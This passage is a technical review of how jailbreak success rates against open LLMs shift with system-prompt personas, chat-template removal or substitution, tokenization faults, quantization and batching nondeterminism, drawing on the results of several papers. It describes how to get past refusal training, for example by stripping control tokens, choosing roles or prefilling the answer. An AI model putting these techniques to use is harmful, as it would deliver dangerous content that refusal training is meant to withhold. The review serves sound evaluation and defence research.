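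Park and colleagues compared five personalities with the default state in each of the 21 combinations. Averaged over all 105 comparisons, the success rate was less than half a percentage point higher with a personality. They stress that at least one personality gave a higher rate than the default in 18 combinations, but this overstates the danger because it compares the highest of five rates with a single one. In nine of those 18, the highest-scoring personality succeeded on at most two more requests than the default. Individual personalities raised or lowered the rate, so a test in the default state can overestimate or underestimate success with a given personality.

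No personality trait consistently raised or lowered attack success. The conscientious personality produced the 58% result for LAA on Llama 2 7B but left AutoDAN's success rate on the same model at 16%. The agreeable personality cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 54% to 2% but raised LAA's on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 10%.

Because few operators would want a neurotic assistant, Park and colleagues also tested 15 job-like roles from a public collection of user-shared prompts. With LAA on Llama 2 13B, success was 14% by default and ranged from 4% ("Performance Engineer") to 64% ("Philosophy Tutor") across the roles. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 roles raised success, from 2% to between 10% ("Executive Assistant") and 86% ("Creative Writing Coach"). The subject of a role predicts its effect poorly. "Data Analyst" gave 74% on the 7B model but 12% on the 13B model, slightly below the default.

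The size of these changes also depends on what the default state contained. Park and colleagues contrast it with deployed models that have been given prior context, which suggests that the default had no system prompt. If the attack software instead supplied Llama 2's old safety prompt, each new role would also have removed the safety rules, and that removal would explain part of the jump from 2%. This explanation would fit the results on Llama 2 7B, where all 20 ordinary prompts raised LAA's success, although several lowered it on the 13B model.

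### Other requests and tailored attacks

The biggest effect didn't appear on every set of requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, LAA's success on Llama 2 7B again rose steeply, from 1.5% in the default state to 53.9% with the conscientious personality, but on MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench it was 0% in all six states. Park and colleagues used a phrase-matching judge for these two sets, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because success on the original 50 requests still rose from 2% to 56% with such a judge. Something about the AdvBench requests, or how LAA handles them, seems to matter. On Llama 2 13B, LAA's success did vary on the other sets, ranging from 7% to 50% on MaliciousInstruct.

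Among the 520 requests, the share that failed in every state varied by subject. It was about 12% for the 162 requests for malicious software, 67% for the 12 about terrorist content and 60% for the 10 about child endangerment. The last two percentages are rough because the groups are so small.

Park and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows the role can do better by building the LAA attack with that role in place. Across all seven models, the largest change in success rate was a fall, from 54% to 42%. On average, about 80% of the optimised suffixes were identical to those built in the default state, so LAA had hardly adapted to the role. An attack that searches more widely, or one that rewrites the whole prompt, might gain more from knowing the role.

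### Wording and meaning

If a personality changes success through its meaning, other descriptions of the same personality should have a similar effect. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each of the five prompts and kept ten close paraphrases of each. They then repeated the LAA test on Llama 2 13B, where the default rate was 14%:

| Personality | Original prompt | Average of ten paraphrases | Range of paraphrases |
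|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 38% | 46.8% | 40–56% |
| Neurotic | 22% | 36.8% | 24–46% |
| Extraverted | 18% | 34.8% | 26–48% |
| Conscientious | 14% | 20.0% | 12–30% |
| Agreeable | 6% | 18.4% | 8–32% |

The paraphrases kept the five personalities in the same order, and the choice of personality accounted for about 74% of the variance among the 50 rates. Park and colleagues read this as evidence that meaning has a consistent effect when the model and the attack stay the same.

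The table also shows how much wording matters. Of the 50 paraphrases, 46 gave a higher success rate than the original prompt, three gave the same rate and one gave a lower rate. The original agreeable prompt had a 6% success rate, below the default's 14%, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4%, so a researcher who tried only one wording could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

### A signal inside the model

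Park and colleagues then checked whether these differences appear in the model's activations. They recorded Llama 2 13B's activations at the last input token, just before it began to answer, for the 50 LAA prompts in all six states. A simple classifier learned a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. Given a random success and a random failure, it ranked the success higher about 97% of the time. Each state's average position along this direction had a correlation of 0.94 with its success rate.

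Such a high correlation is not very surprising, because the classifier learned to tell successes from failures using these same six states. If it does that well, a state with more successes will almost automatically have a higher average. The 15 job-like roles are a better test because the classifier hadn't seen them. For those roles the correlation was 0.61, so position along the direction accounted for about 37% of the variance in success.

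Neither result shows that movement along this direction causes the model to comply, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it does. They found the direction from successful and failed attacks and only observed it. Arditi and colleagues, who found their refusal direction in a different way, had causal evidence because the model's behaviour changed when they erased or added it.

### Summarising sensitivity in one number

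To express how much a success rate depends on the system prompt, Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator. It uses the standard deviation of the success rates across a set $S$ of system prompts:

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(a_s-\bar a\right)^2}$$

Here $a_s$ is the success rate with prompt $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\bar a$ is the average of these rates. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the indicator runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the rate is the same for every prompt.

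For LAA on Llama 2 7B, the six rates are 0.02, 0.14, 0.58, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.44. Their average is 0.24, the mean of the squared deviations is 0.04, and the standard deviation is 0.2. The indicator is therefore $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

The indicator can distinguish models that have similar attack success rates in the default state. LAA succeeds on 88% of requests against Llama 3 8B and 90% against Llama 3.1 8B, but the indicator is 0.881 for the first and 0.621 for the second.

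A high value doesn't mean that a model is safe, because the value is high both when an attack nearly always works (0.977 for Vicuna under LAA) and when it never works (1.000 for Llama 3 8B under AutoDAN). The indicator also doesn't show whether the personalities raise or lower the success rate. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same value under LAA, yet every personality raised success on the first and lowered it on the second. The value also depends on which prompts are in the set, and Park and colleagues say that their five personalities don't represent the range of prompts in real use. They tested models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size on the much larger models of 2026.

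### Part of the model or a separate defence?

A default safety prompt is hard to classify as either part of the model or separate from it. The developer supplies it with the weights, but anyone running the weights can delete it, and Meta changed Llama 2's default without retraining the model.

The boundary between a defence and a setting of the target model can be arbitrary. Xu and colleagues tested a defence called Self-Reminder, which adds two sentences telling the model to be responsible and to avoid harmful content. The same two sentences end the safety prompt in their comparison of system prompts, where they count as a setting of the target model. As a defence, the reminder cut AutoDAN's success from 32% to 2% on Llama 2 7B and from 92% to 60% on Vicuna 13B. A reader could credit these drops to the defence or to the model, depending on which part of the paper the figures came from.

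HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt. Arditi and colleagues consider this sensible when the attacker can't reach the system's internals, but less so when the attacker has the weights and can leave the prompt out, so they report success rates with and without it. For their edited Llama 2 7B, the rate is 22.6% with the default prompt and 79.9% without it. Their method therefore looks weaker than GCG, at 34.5%, in the first case and far stronger in the second, but the second comparison is uneven because GCG was tested with the default prompt.

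Which rate is relevant therefore depends on who controls the system prompt. Customers of the online shop can't delete its instructions, so the rate measured with the shop's prompt describes their chances. Meta's default would be irrelevant to the shop if the shop's prompt had replaced it. Someone who downloads the weights can remove any safety rules from the prompt, so a rate measured with those rules in place is a poor guide to what that person can do.

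An attacker who controls the system prompt may also do better by giving the model an ordinary role than by leaving the prompt empty. LAA succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 2 7B in the default state and on 86% when the system prompt made the model a creative writing coach. The attacker can try many roles and keep the one that works best, just as an attacker who samples many answers can keep the most harmful one.

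Comparing two developers' refusal training is harder still. If each model runs with its own default system prompt, the test compares the prompts as well as the models. A shared prompt removes that difference, but Arditi and colleagues' results show that the same prompt can affect one model much more than another. With Llama 2's safety rules, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests and the edited Qwen 7B to 75.5%. Without a system prompt, the order reversed, with Llama 2 at 79.9% and Qwen at 74.8%.

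## Chat templates: what happens when the expected format is changed

Removing the control tokens that mark roles and turns in a chat template can make a model give harmful answers to many requests it would otherwise refuse. Replacing them with another model's tokens often has little effect and sometimes makes the model refuse more.

### The template as a sequence

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a conversation with a single user message as

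$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The token $b$ starts a turn, $r_1$ marks the user's role, $m$ is the message, $e$ ends the turn, and $r_2$ marks the assistant's role. If a customer asks "Where is my parcel?", that question is $m$, the template supplies everything else, and the model writes its answer after $r_2$.

An experimenter can change the format without touching the message. Removing all the control tokens leaves only $m$. Substituting another model's template gives

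$$x' = b' \oplus r_1' \oplus m \oplus e' \oplus b' \oplus r_2'$$

Jiang and colleagues call both changes attacks, but the changes alter the configuration $\phi$ in the formula for the attack success rate. An ordinary jailbreak instead rewrites the message inside the usual template.

Refusal might depend on the format because developers usually teach it with examples in the model's own template. Those examples fit both the rule "refuse harmful requests" and the narrower rule "refuse harmful requests that arrive as a user's turn", and the training doesn't favor either. In the two-token example, part of refusal's lead may come from the template. If removing the template cut the lead from 3 points to 0.5, the chance of a harmful answer at temperature 1 would rise from 5% to 38%.

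### Removing the template and replacing it

Jiang and colleagues ran the 520 AdvBench requests on eight models from 2023 and 2024. They could change the format on only five, because the services for Gemini and the two Claude models didn't allow it. They scored the answers by phrase matching and with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. The classifier's success rates were:

| Target model | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML (OpenAI's format) | Vicuna's template |
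|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (own template) |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | not reported | 77.7% |

Phrase matching gave higher rates when the template was missing. On Vicuna it counted 90.6% of answers as successes, more than twice the classifier's 40.4%. Many of those answers probably neither refused nor helped.

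Removing the control tokens raised jailbreak success on all five models, but substituting a different template barely changed it on Llama 3 and lowered it on Mistral. If refusal required the exact tokens used in training, both changes should have raised success by about the same amount. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training can transfer from one template to another.

Their check of the tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, strengthens this conclusion. The tokenizers of all four open models split ChatML's markers into ordinary fragments, so the models received ChatML as plain text. Vicuna's template also labels the speakers in ordinary words. Both formats still show that a user has spoken and an assistant is about to reply, which may be enough to trigger refusal in some models. A bare request lacks that cue, and the model may treat it as the start of a document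 to continue.

The other two models don't fit this explanation. Vicuna was almost as vulnerable with ChatML as with no template, and GPT-3.5 was equally vulnerable with Vicuna's template and with none. Vicuna was built from Llama 2 and shares its vocabulary, so both models split the markers the same way. Jiang and colleagues therefore rule out vocabulary as the reason Llama 2 and Vicuna reacted so differently to ChatML, which leaves differences in training as a likely explanation.

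Changing the format can also make a jailbreak look much stronger. On Llama 2 7B, removing the control tokens raised GCG's success rate from 32.9% to 51.2%. It raised the success rate of GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written jailbreak prompts, from 7.3% to 83.3%. Removing the tokens without using an attack succeeded only 12.7% of the time. A researcher who left out the template by mistake could attribute the whole 83.3% to the attack.

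According to *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), even one extra character at the end of a template can be enough to get around refusal. The paper adds that developers often document their training templates poorly, which makes accidental differences between software libraries more likely.

### A factor of ten billion

Jiang and colleagues also report that removing the control tokens made the desired harmful text more likely by a factor of $10^{10}$. For 50 instructions, they compared the probability of a particular harmful opening, $y$, with and without the template. The openings were one to ten tokens long. The ratio for an opening of $n$ tokens is a product:

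$$\frac{P(y_{1:n}\mid m)}{P(y_{1:n}\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_t\mid m,\,y_{<t})}{P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

If each of ten tokens becomes ten times as likely, the whole opening becomes $10^{10}$ times as likely. Because these factors multiply, the total increase grows quickly with the opening's length, even when the increase at each token is modest.

A few extreme cases can dominate an average of such ratios. If 49 instructions had a ratio of 1 and the last had a ratio of $5 \times 10^{11}$, the average would be about $10^{10}$, although the template made no difference to 98% of the instructions. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, would be only 1.7.

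A probability can also rise by a large ratio and still be negligible. An opening that goes from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-8}$ becomes ten billion times as likely but will still almost never appear, and it is only one of many ways to begin a harmful answer. The success rates in the table better show the size of the effect. Removing the control tokens raised Mistral's rate by a factor of 2.4. The two Llama models have no such factor because their rates started at zero.

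### Tests on newer models

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed different parts of the template from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. They used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, with five test prompts for each:

| Format | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% |
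| Without the sequence-start and end-of-turn tokens | 16.4% |
| Without the role tags | 22.3% |
| Plain text labelled as an instruction and a response | 35.4% |
| Request alone | 35.7% |

No single component accounts for the whole increase. The plain-text labels gave no more protection than the bare request, whereas Vicuna's plain-text format had kept Llama 3 8B at 1.5%. The difference may be because Vicuna's labels name a user and an assistant, while "instruction" and "response" don't necessarily indicate a conversation. The two experiments used different models and requests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

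Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TemplateFuzz*, automated the search for altered templates and reached an average success rate of 98.2% on twelve open models when any of the five best templates could count, and they observed that simply dropping the template can yield gibberish. For comparison, they repeated Jiang and colleagues' format changes on six models, including two from 2025 (Gemma 3 and Qwen3). They also measured how much accuracy each model lost on 1,140 multiple-choice questions:

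| Target model | Success without control tokens | Success with the two substitute templates | Accuracy lost without control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5% | 19.4% and 27.1% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73.1% | 12.9% and 26.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.9% | 1.0% and 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.8% | 1.4% and 7.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 1.5% and 5.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 37.5% and 56.7% | 3.6% |

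With the normal template, plain requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on every model except DeepSeek 7B, where the rate was 11.7%. On the two Llama models, they again succeeded far less often when the template was replaced with another than when it was removed. Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, so safety doesn't always transfer between templates.

The Qwen3 result is puzzling because one of the substitute templates was ChatML, and Qwen's own template already uses ChatML's markers. That switch should have changed little. A less visible difference, such as a missing default system prompt or line break, may have contributed.

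The loss of accuracy also affects what the success rates mean. Without its template, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 67.1% of the requests, but it also became much worse at ordinary questions. Shen and colleagues counted meaningless answers as failed attacks, so gibberish shouldn't explain that rate if their rule-based judge recognised it.

### How training can tie refusal to the format

To test whether safety training creates the dependence, we can compare a model before and after that training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, did this with three reasoning models. They trained each one to refuse, either on example answers (supervised training) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They then tested it on three sets of harmful prompts with and without the template. The average increase in attack success without the template, in percentage points,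 was:

| Model | Before this training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe the dependence as a shortcut. The model ties refusal to markers that appear in every training example because they are easier to learn from than a user's intent. In one reinforcement-learning run, the gap between the two formats widened during the first 40 steps and then narrowed. The gap can be large on individual test sets. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 1.4% of the prompts in one set with the template and 27.8% without it.

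The small average changes before safety training are somewhat misleading because larger changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Removing the template from the 14B DeepSeek model lowered attack success by 13 points on one set of prompts and raised it by 12 on another. The model was already sensitive to format, but the direction of the effect varied between prompt sets. After safety training, removing the template raised attack success on all three sets. Part of that consistency is unavoidable, because when a model already blocks nearly every harmful prompt, attack success can hardly fall further.

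Training on harmless material can also change how refusal depends on format. Budathoki and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones on ordinary instructions, using either the chat template or plain text, and tested all of them in the chat template. Gemma 2 2B complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before this training, 51.4% after training in the chat template, and 19.2% after training in plain text. Similarly, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that safety suffered when Llama 2 was fine-tuned and tested in the same template. In both cases, training seems to have weakened refusal most in the format it used.

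After such training, the normal template may no longer be the safest. Budathoki and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 3B in the chat template, and jailbreaks against it succeeded 39.8% of the time with the full template. Removing the sequence-start and end-of-turn tokens lowered the rate to 25.8%, although the same change had raised the original model's rate.

### Where the refusal decision passes through

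Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so only the markers between the message and the answer can carry information about the message. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined these closing markers in six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. When a request was harmful, many attention heads (the components that gather information from earlier tokens) shifted attention from the message to the closing markers.

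To test whether this mattered, Leong and colleagues replaced some of the models' internal values for a harmful request with values from a harmless one. Replacing them at the closing markers changed a measure of compliance much more than replacing them in the message. When they kept the replacement while the models wrote their answers, the models complied with many harmful requests whose wording hadn't changed.

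*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a related signal in a wider range of models, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Activations at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn separate harmful from harmless content, and the separation improves when these tokens are inserted later in a harmful answer.

These results show where information about harm collects when the template is in place, but not that refusal needs those particular tokens. The closing markers sit between the message and the answer, so a model might use whatever tokens occupy that position. The low jailbreak success rates against Llama models with foreign templates suggest that other tokens can also support refusal. Leong and colleagues also caution that some safety-trained models may not have this weakness.

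### Text in the model's own turn

Text that an attacker places in the model's turn, after $r_2$, also raises success. Jiang and colleagues treat this as the same vulnerability, because the template reserves that space for the model. But all the control tokens stay in place, and the model still receives the request as a user's turn. The added text works by fixing how the answer begins, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment with five supplied tokens, so it is better counted as a different attack and reported separately from the effect of changing the template.

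### What it costs to remove the dependence

Jiang and colleagues used adversarial training to try to teach Vicuna to refuse requests in altered formats. They trained on 60% of the AdvBench requests and tested on the rest. After 20 passes through the training data, jailbreak success fell from 40.4% to zero without control tokens and from 37.9% to zero with ChatML. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction following, dropped from 6.28 to 6.02.

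The effect on the score varied with the training recipe. After only five passes, the score was 6.15, but attacks using ChatML still succeeded on 33.3% of requests. When Jiang and colleagues mixed in harmless examples, scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36. The best of these models scored higher than the original Vicuna, but ChatML attacks again succeeded 33.3% of the time. No recipe preserved the original score and kept success rates low in every format. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt, with no retraining, lowered the score to 6.07, and attacks without control tokens still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

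Liu and colleagues tried to remove the model's dependence on the template during safety training. For each example, they also trained the model to give the same answer while preventing it from attending to the template. Adding only this step to the supervised training of the 7B DeepSeek model cut the average gap between formats from 12.8 points to 4.8. With the template, the model blocked 91.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 90.2% without the extra step. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell from 62.1 to 60.7, mainly because of a seven-point drop on one of them.

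The prompt format can also affect how well a safety repair works. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) compares methods for restoring refusals after an attacker has trained a model to stop refusing. With one existing method, the attack success rate on Llama 2 was 3.1% when the deployed model used the same template as the attacker, but 46.3% when it received raw text. Testing only with the matching template would have made the repair look nearly complete.

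## Unnoticed differences in formatting, numerical precision and software

Two careful researchers can run the same attack on the same model with different configurations because their software sets some options automatically. It may supply a slightly different chat template, round the model's weights or process requests in groups. Some of these differences change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points, while others have effects too small to distinguish from chance.

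### One attack in six setups

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in six setups that a researcher might plausibly use. Each run covered the first 100 HarmBench requests, with 250 optimisation steps per request. They tested the prompt from every step with one greedy answer and counted a request as a success if any of those answers was harmful, so these are best-of-K rates. The 95% intervals come from Wilson's formula for a sample of 100:

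| Change from the reference setup | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Meta's template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights) | 77% | 68–84% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% | 77–91% |
| Token filter from GCG's official code | 78% | 69–85% |
| Non-ASCII tokens allowed in the suffix | 73% | 64–81% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% | 61–79% |
| No system message | 47% | 38–57% |

Only the last row clearly differs from the reference. Removing the system message lowered success by 30 points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 43. The other four rates are within 8 points of the reference, and chance could explain differences of that size if each row were a separate sample. The 14-point gap between 85% and 71% would be significant in an ordinary test, but it is the largest of ten gaps among the first five rows, so it is weaker evidence of a real difference.

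All six runs used the same requests, so a paired comparison could detect smaller effects. That comparison requires the number of requests that changed outcome, which can't be worked out from the published rates. If the Hugging Face template turned eight failures into successes and had no other effect, the p-value would be about 0.008. If it turned 14 failures into successes and six successes into failures, the p-value would be about 0.12. The filter may also have changed in that run, since the paper's table lists the strict filter and the text lists the official one.

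Removing safety rules usually makes attacks more successful, but Llama 3.1's default system message contains only dates, so leaving it out removes no instruction to refuse. Beyer and colleagues use the drop in success without the message to argue for following developers' instructions on system prompts, but they don't test why it happened. Training may have included few conversations without the message, making the compliant opening that GCG aims for less likely in that format. The model might also refuse more firmly there. Testing each set of finished suffixes in the other setup would help show whether effective suffixes were harder to find or the model was more resistant.

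### An invisible token

A mistake in the attack's code can make the target model look safer than it is. Beyer and colleagues show this with GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B, which always begins its answers with a space token. The space disappears when software converts the tokens to text, so a researcher reading the answers won't notice it.

To make a chosen opening such as "Sure, here" more likely, GCG minimises the loss

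$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the formatted conversation with the suffix and $y_t$ is the opening's token number $t$. Llama 2's tokenizer doesn't put the space token in front of the opening, even with the correct template, so the researcher has to insert it by hand. Without it, GCG tries to make "Sure" the very first token, where the model expects a space.

Suppose the model starts with the space token 99.9% of the time and follows it with "Sure" 5% of the time, but starts directly with "Sure" only 0.05% of the time. The correct opening, with the space, then has a probability of about 5%, a hundred times that of the misaligned opening without it. If the target omits the space, GCG must move probability away from the space token, which Beyer and colleagues describe as much harder than shifting it between ordinary words. If the model still opens with a space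 when it answers, the suffix was also optimised for a sequence the model doesn't produce.

After 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 HarmBench requests with the space token and 63% without it. The model, its template and the requests were the same in both runs. The drop of 28 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 17 to 39 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

*AdversariaLLM*, the testing toolbox, also reports a gain of up to 28% from its tokenization fixes, with the same attack on the same model. Both figures probably result from much the same fault.

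### Prompts that no user could send

GCG works directly with tokens, but a user of a hosted model sends text, which the service splits into tokens. Some token sequences can't arise from any text a user could type. An attack that relies on such a sequence may succeed in the laboratory but fail when someone sends it as text.

Control tokens are the clearest example of an unnoticed formatting difference. If an attack's search is allowed to put them in a suffix, the suffix can close the user's turn early or open the model's turn. The researcher would then report a change to the chat template as an ordinary jailbreak. Attack software normally excludes these tokens, but Beyer and colleagues found that GCG's official code fails to exclude some that developers added to the tokenizer later. Someone who runs the weights locally can insert control tokens, but can also change the template directly.

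Ordinary tokens can also merge when the prompt is converted to text and tokenized again. Suppose a request ends in "par" and the suffix begins with "cel". The attack software handles them as two tokens, but once they are joined as text, the tokenizer may encode "parcel" as one. The official filter converts the suffix to text and back to check that its tokens stay the same. It checks the suffix alone, so it can't detect a merger with the text next to it.

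*AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation and checks the complete sequence. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this check rejected 56.4% of candidates, while the official filter rejected 54.7%. The difference averages only about four candidates per run, but it affected 94% of runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed existing filters were impossible to send.

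In the six-setup experiment, the two filters gave almost the same success rate (77% and 78%), so a weak filter may barely change the overall rate while still letting through individual prompts that don't work. Beyer and colleagues recommend that attack software store each prompt as a string a user could submit in a chat. Anyone who repeats the test then starts from the same text, which the target's own tokenizer splits into tokens.

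### Rounded weights

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, and quantization cuts this to 8, 4 or 2. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit model's success rate was 6 points lower than that of the reference run, which differed only in precision, and this drop could be chance. The 14% drop they report compares the 8-bit model with the run that used Hugging Face's template.

Larger tests show that the rounding method matters as well as the number of bits. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, gave two models 1,067 harmful questions without any jailbreak. A judge model rated these shares of the answers as safe:

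| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ method | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit, QUIK method | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit, QUIP# method | 84.4% | 79.5% |

The quantization method QUIP# more than doubled the share of Llama's answers that weren't rated safe, from 6.9% to 15.6%. QUIK left Llama's share unchanged but had the largest effect on Mistral. A paper that mentions only "4-bit weights" therefore omits the choice of quantization method, which can change the result by several percentage points.

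Quantization could make jailbreaks more or less successful, and these results don't predict which. A quantized model may refuse plain requests less reliably but also be worse at following an elaborate attack prompt. Kharinaev and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

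Greedy decoding should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but the token scores can vary slightly because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s together first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

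Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to how a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its parallel calculations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, so parallel calculation alone doesn't make the output vary.

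The article identifies batch size as the main cause. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects the order in which its software adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. The server would repeat its output exactly if the whole batch were the same, but a user can't see or control the other requests.

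Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model the same harmless question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and eight began "New York City". With software that fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order raised the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

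Such tiny errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's top token for prompts processed alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 320 of 32,640 predictions with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 with the more precise float16 and none with 32-bit numbers. In a similar float16 test, every change occurred where the two best scores differed by less than 0.05.

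In the two-token example, a lead of 0.05 for refusal means a 49% chance of compliance at temperature 1. In float16, batching would therefore change the greedy answer only for requests that the model complies with about half the time when sampling. Bfloat16 is less precise, so batching can change the answer at somewhat larger leads.

A test may miss the effect of batching, depending on the input length and batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no effect with 512-token inputs at any batch size they tried. With 384-token inputs, they found an effect at batch sizes of 8 and 16 but not at 32.

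Splitting a model across several GPUs adds more variation, because each GPU computes part of a sum and the number of GPUs affects how the parts combine. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy had a standard deviation across the setups of 0.94 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0.13 points in 32-bit arithmetic. A reasoning model's accuracy on a much smaller competition test had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in bfloat16. In a long chain of reasoning, an early difference can affect more of the text that follows.

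Users of a commercial service can see the combined effect of these differences but cannot trace its cause. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0, using harmless prompts because jailbreaks would have broken the provider's terms. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two responses that differ by a single character do not count as an exact match, so the test does not show that refusals vary, only that the text does.

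### How often the refusal itself changes

An answer's wording can change without changing the judge's verdict. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, only 37% of 100-token answers would stay identical. But whether a model refuses often depends on the first few tokens, and most of the changes would come later.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured changes in the verdict directly. The first experiment ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0 and varied the batch size. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts changed. A manual check of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it depends on one reviewer's judgment.

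At that rate, a test of 100 requests would have one changed verdict in about every six repeats. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so the changes would partly cancel out in a success rate. For tests of this size, batching is a much smaller source of error than the choice of requests.

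Kadadekar then reran 55 of the candidate prompts on one server. The label changed for 22 of them with the standard software and for none with the version that fixes the order of additions. This is good evidence that batching caused the changes, at least for these small models on that server.

The effect could be larger for optimised jailbreaks. When an attack only just succeeds, the model is only slightly more likely to comply than to refuse, so a rounding error can change the outcome. Rounding errors could also affect the search for an attack. GCG repeatedly keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, so if two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding error could change which one it keeps and alter the rest of the search.

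### Changing dates and what a toolbox can fix

If a chat template inserts the current date, as Llama 3.1's does, rerunning an evaluation a month later sends the model a different token sequence, even if the code, weights and requests are unchanged. An optimised suffix may be tested with a different date as soon as the day after the search. *AdversariaLLM* warns that this can change a model's behaviour, but doesn't measure the effect.

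The toolbox addresses many of these problems by replacing faulty templates, fixing missing end-of-turn tokens and requiring researchers to choose a numerical format explicitly. It also saves every token the model receives, including the template and system message, so a later user can spot a changed date or replay the original sequence.

Another fix is for batches that contain prompts of different lengths. On these batches, the standard Hugging Face function can produce answers that differ from single-prompt answers by much more than rounding would explain. On Llama 3.1 8B, *AdversariaLLM* reports that its own function reproduced the single-prompt answer 71% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard one. An appendix gives a less impressive result for the same model. On average, 53 tokens matched before the answers diverged, up from 7.5 with the standard function. The two results can't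 describe the same test, because complete matches on 71% of 256-token answers would put the average above 180. On one of the six models in the appendix, Phi-3, the new function did slightly worse than the standard one.

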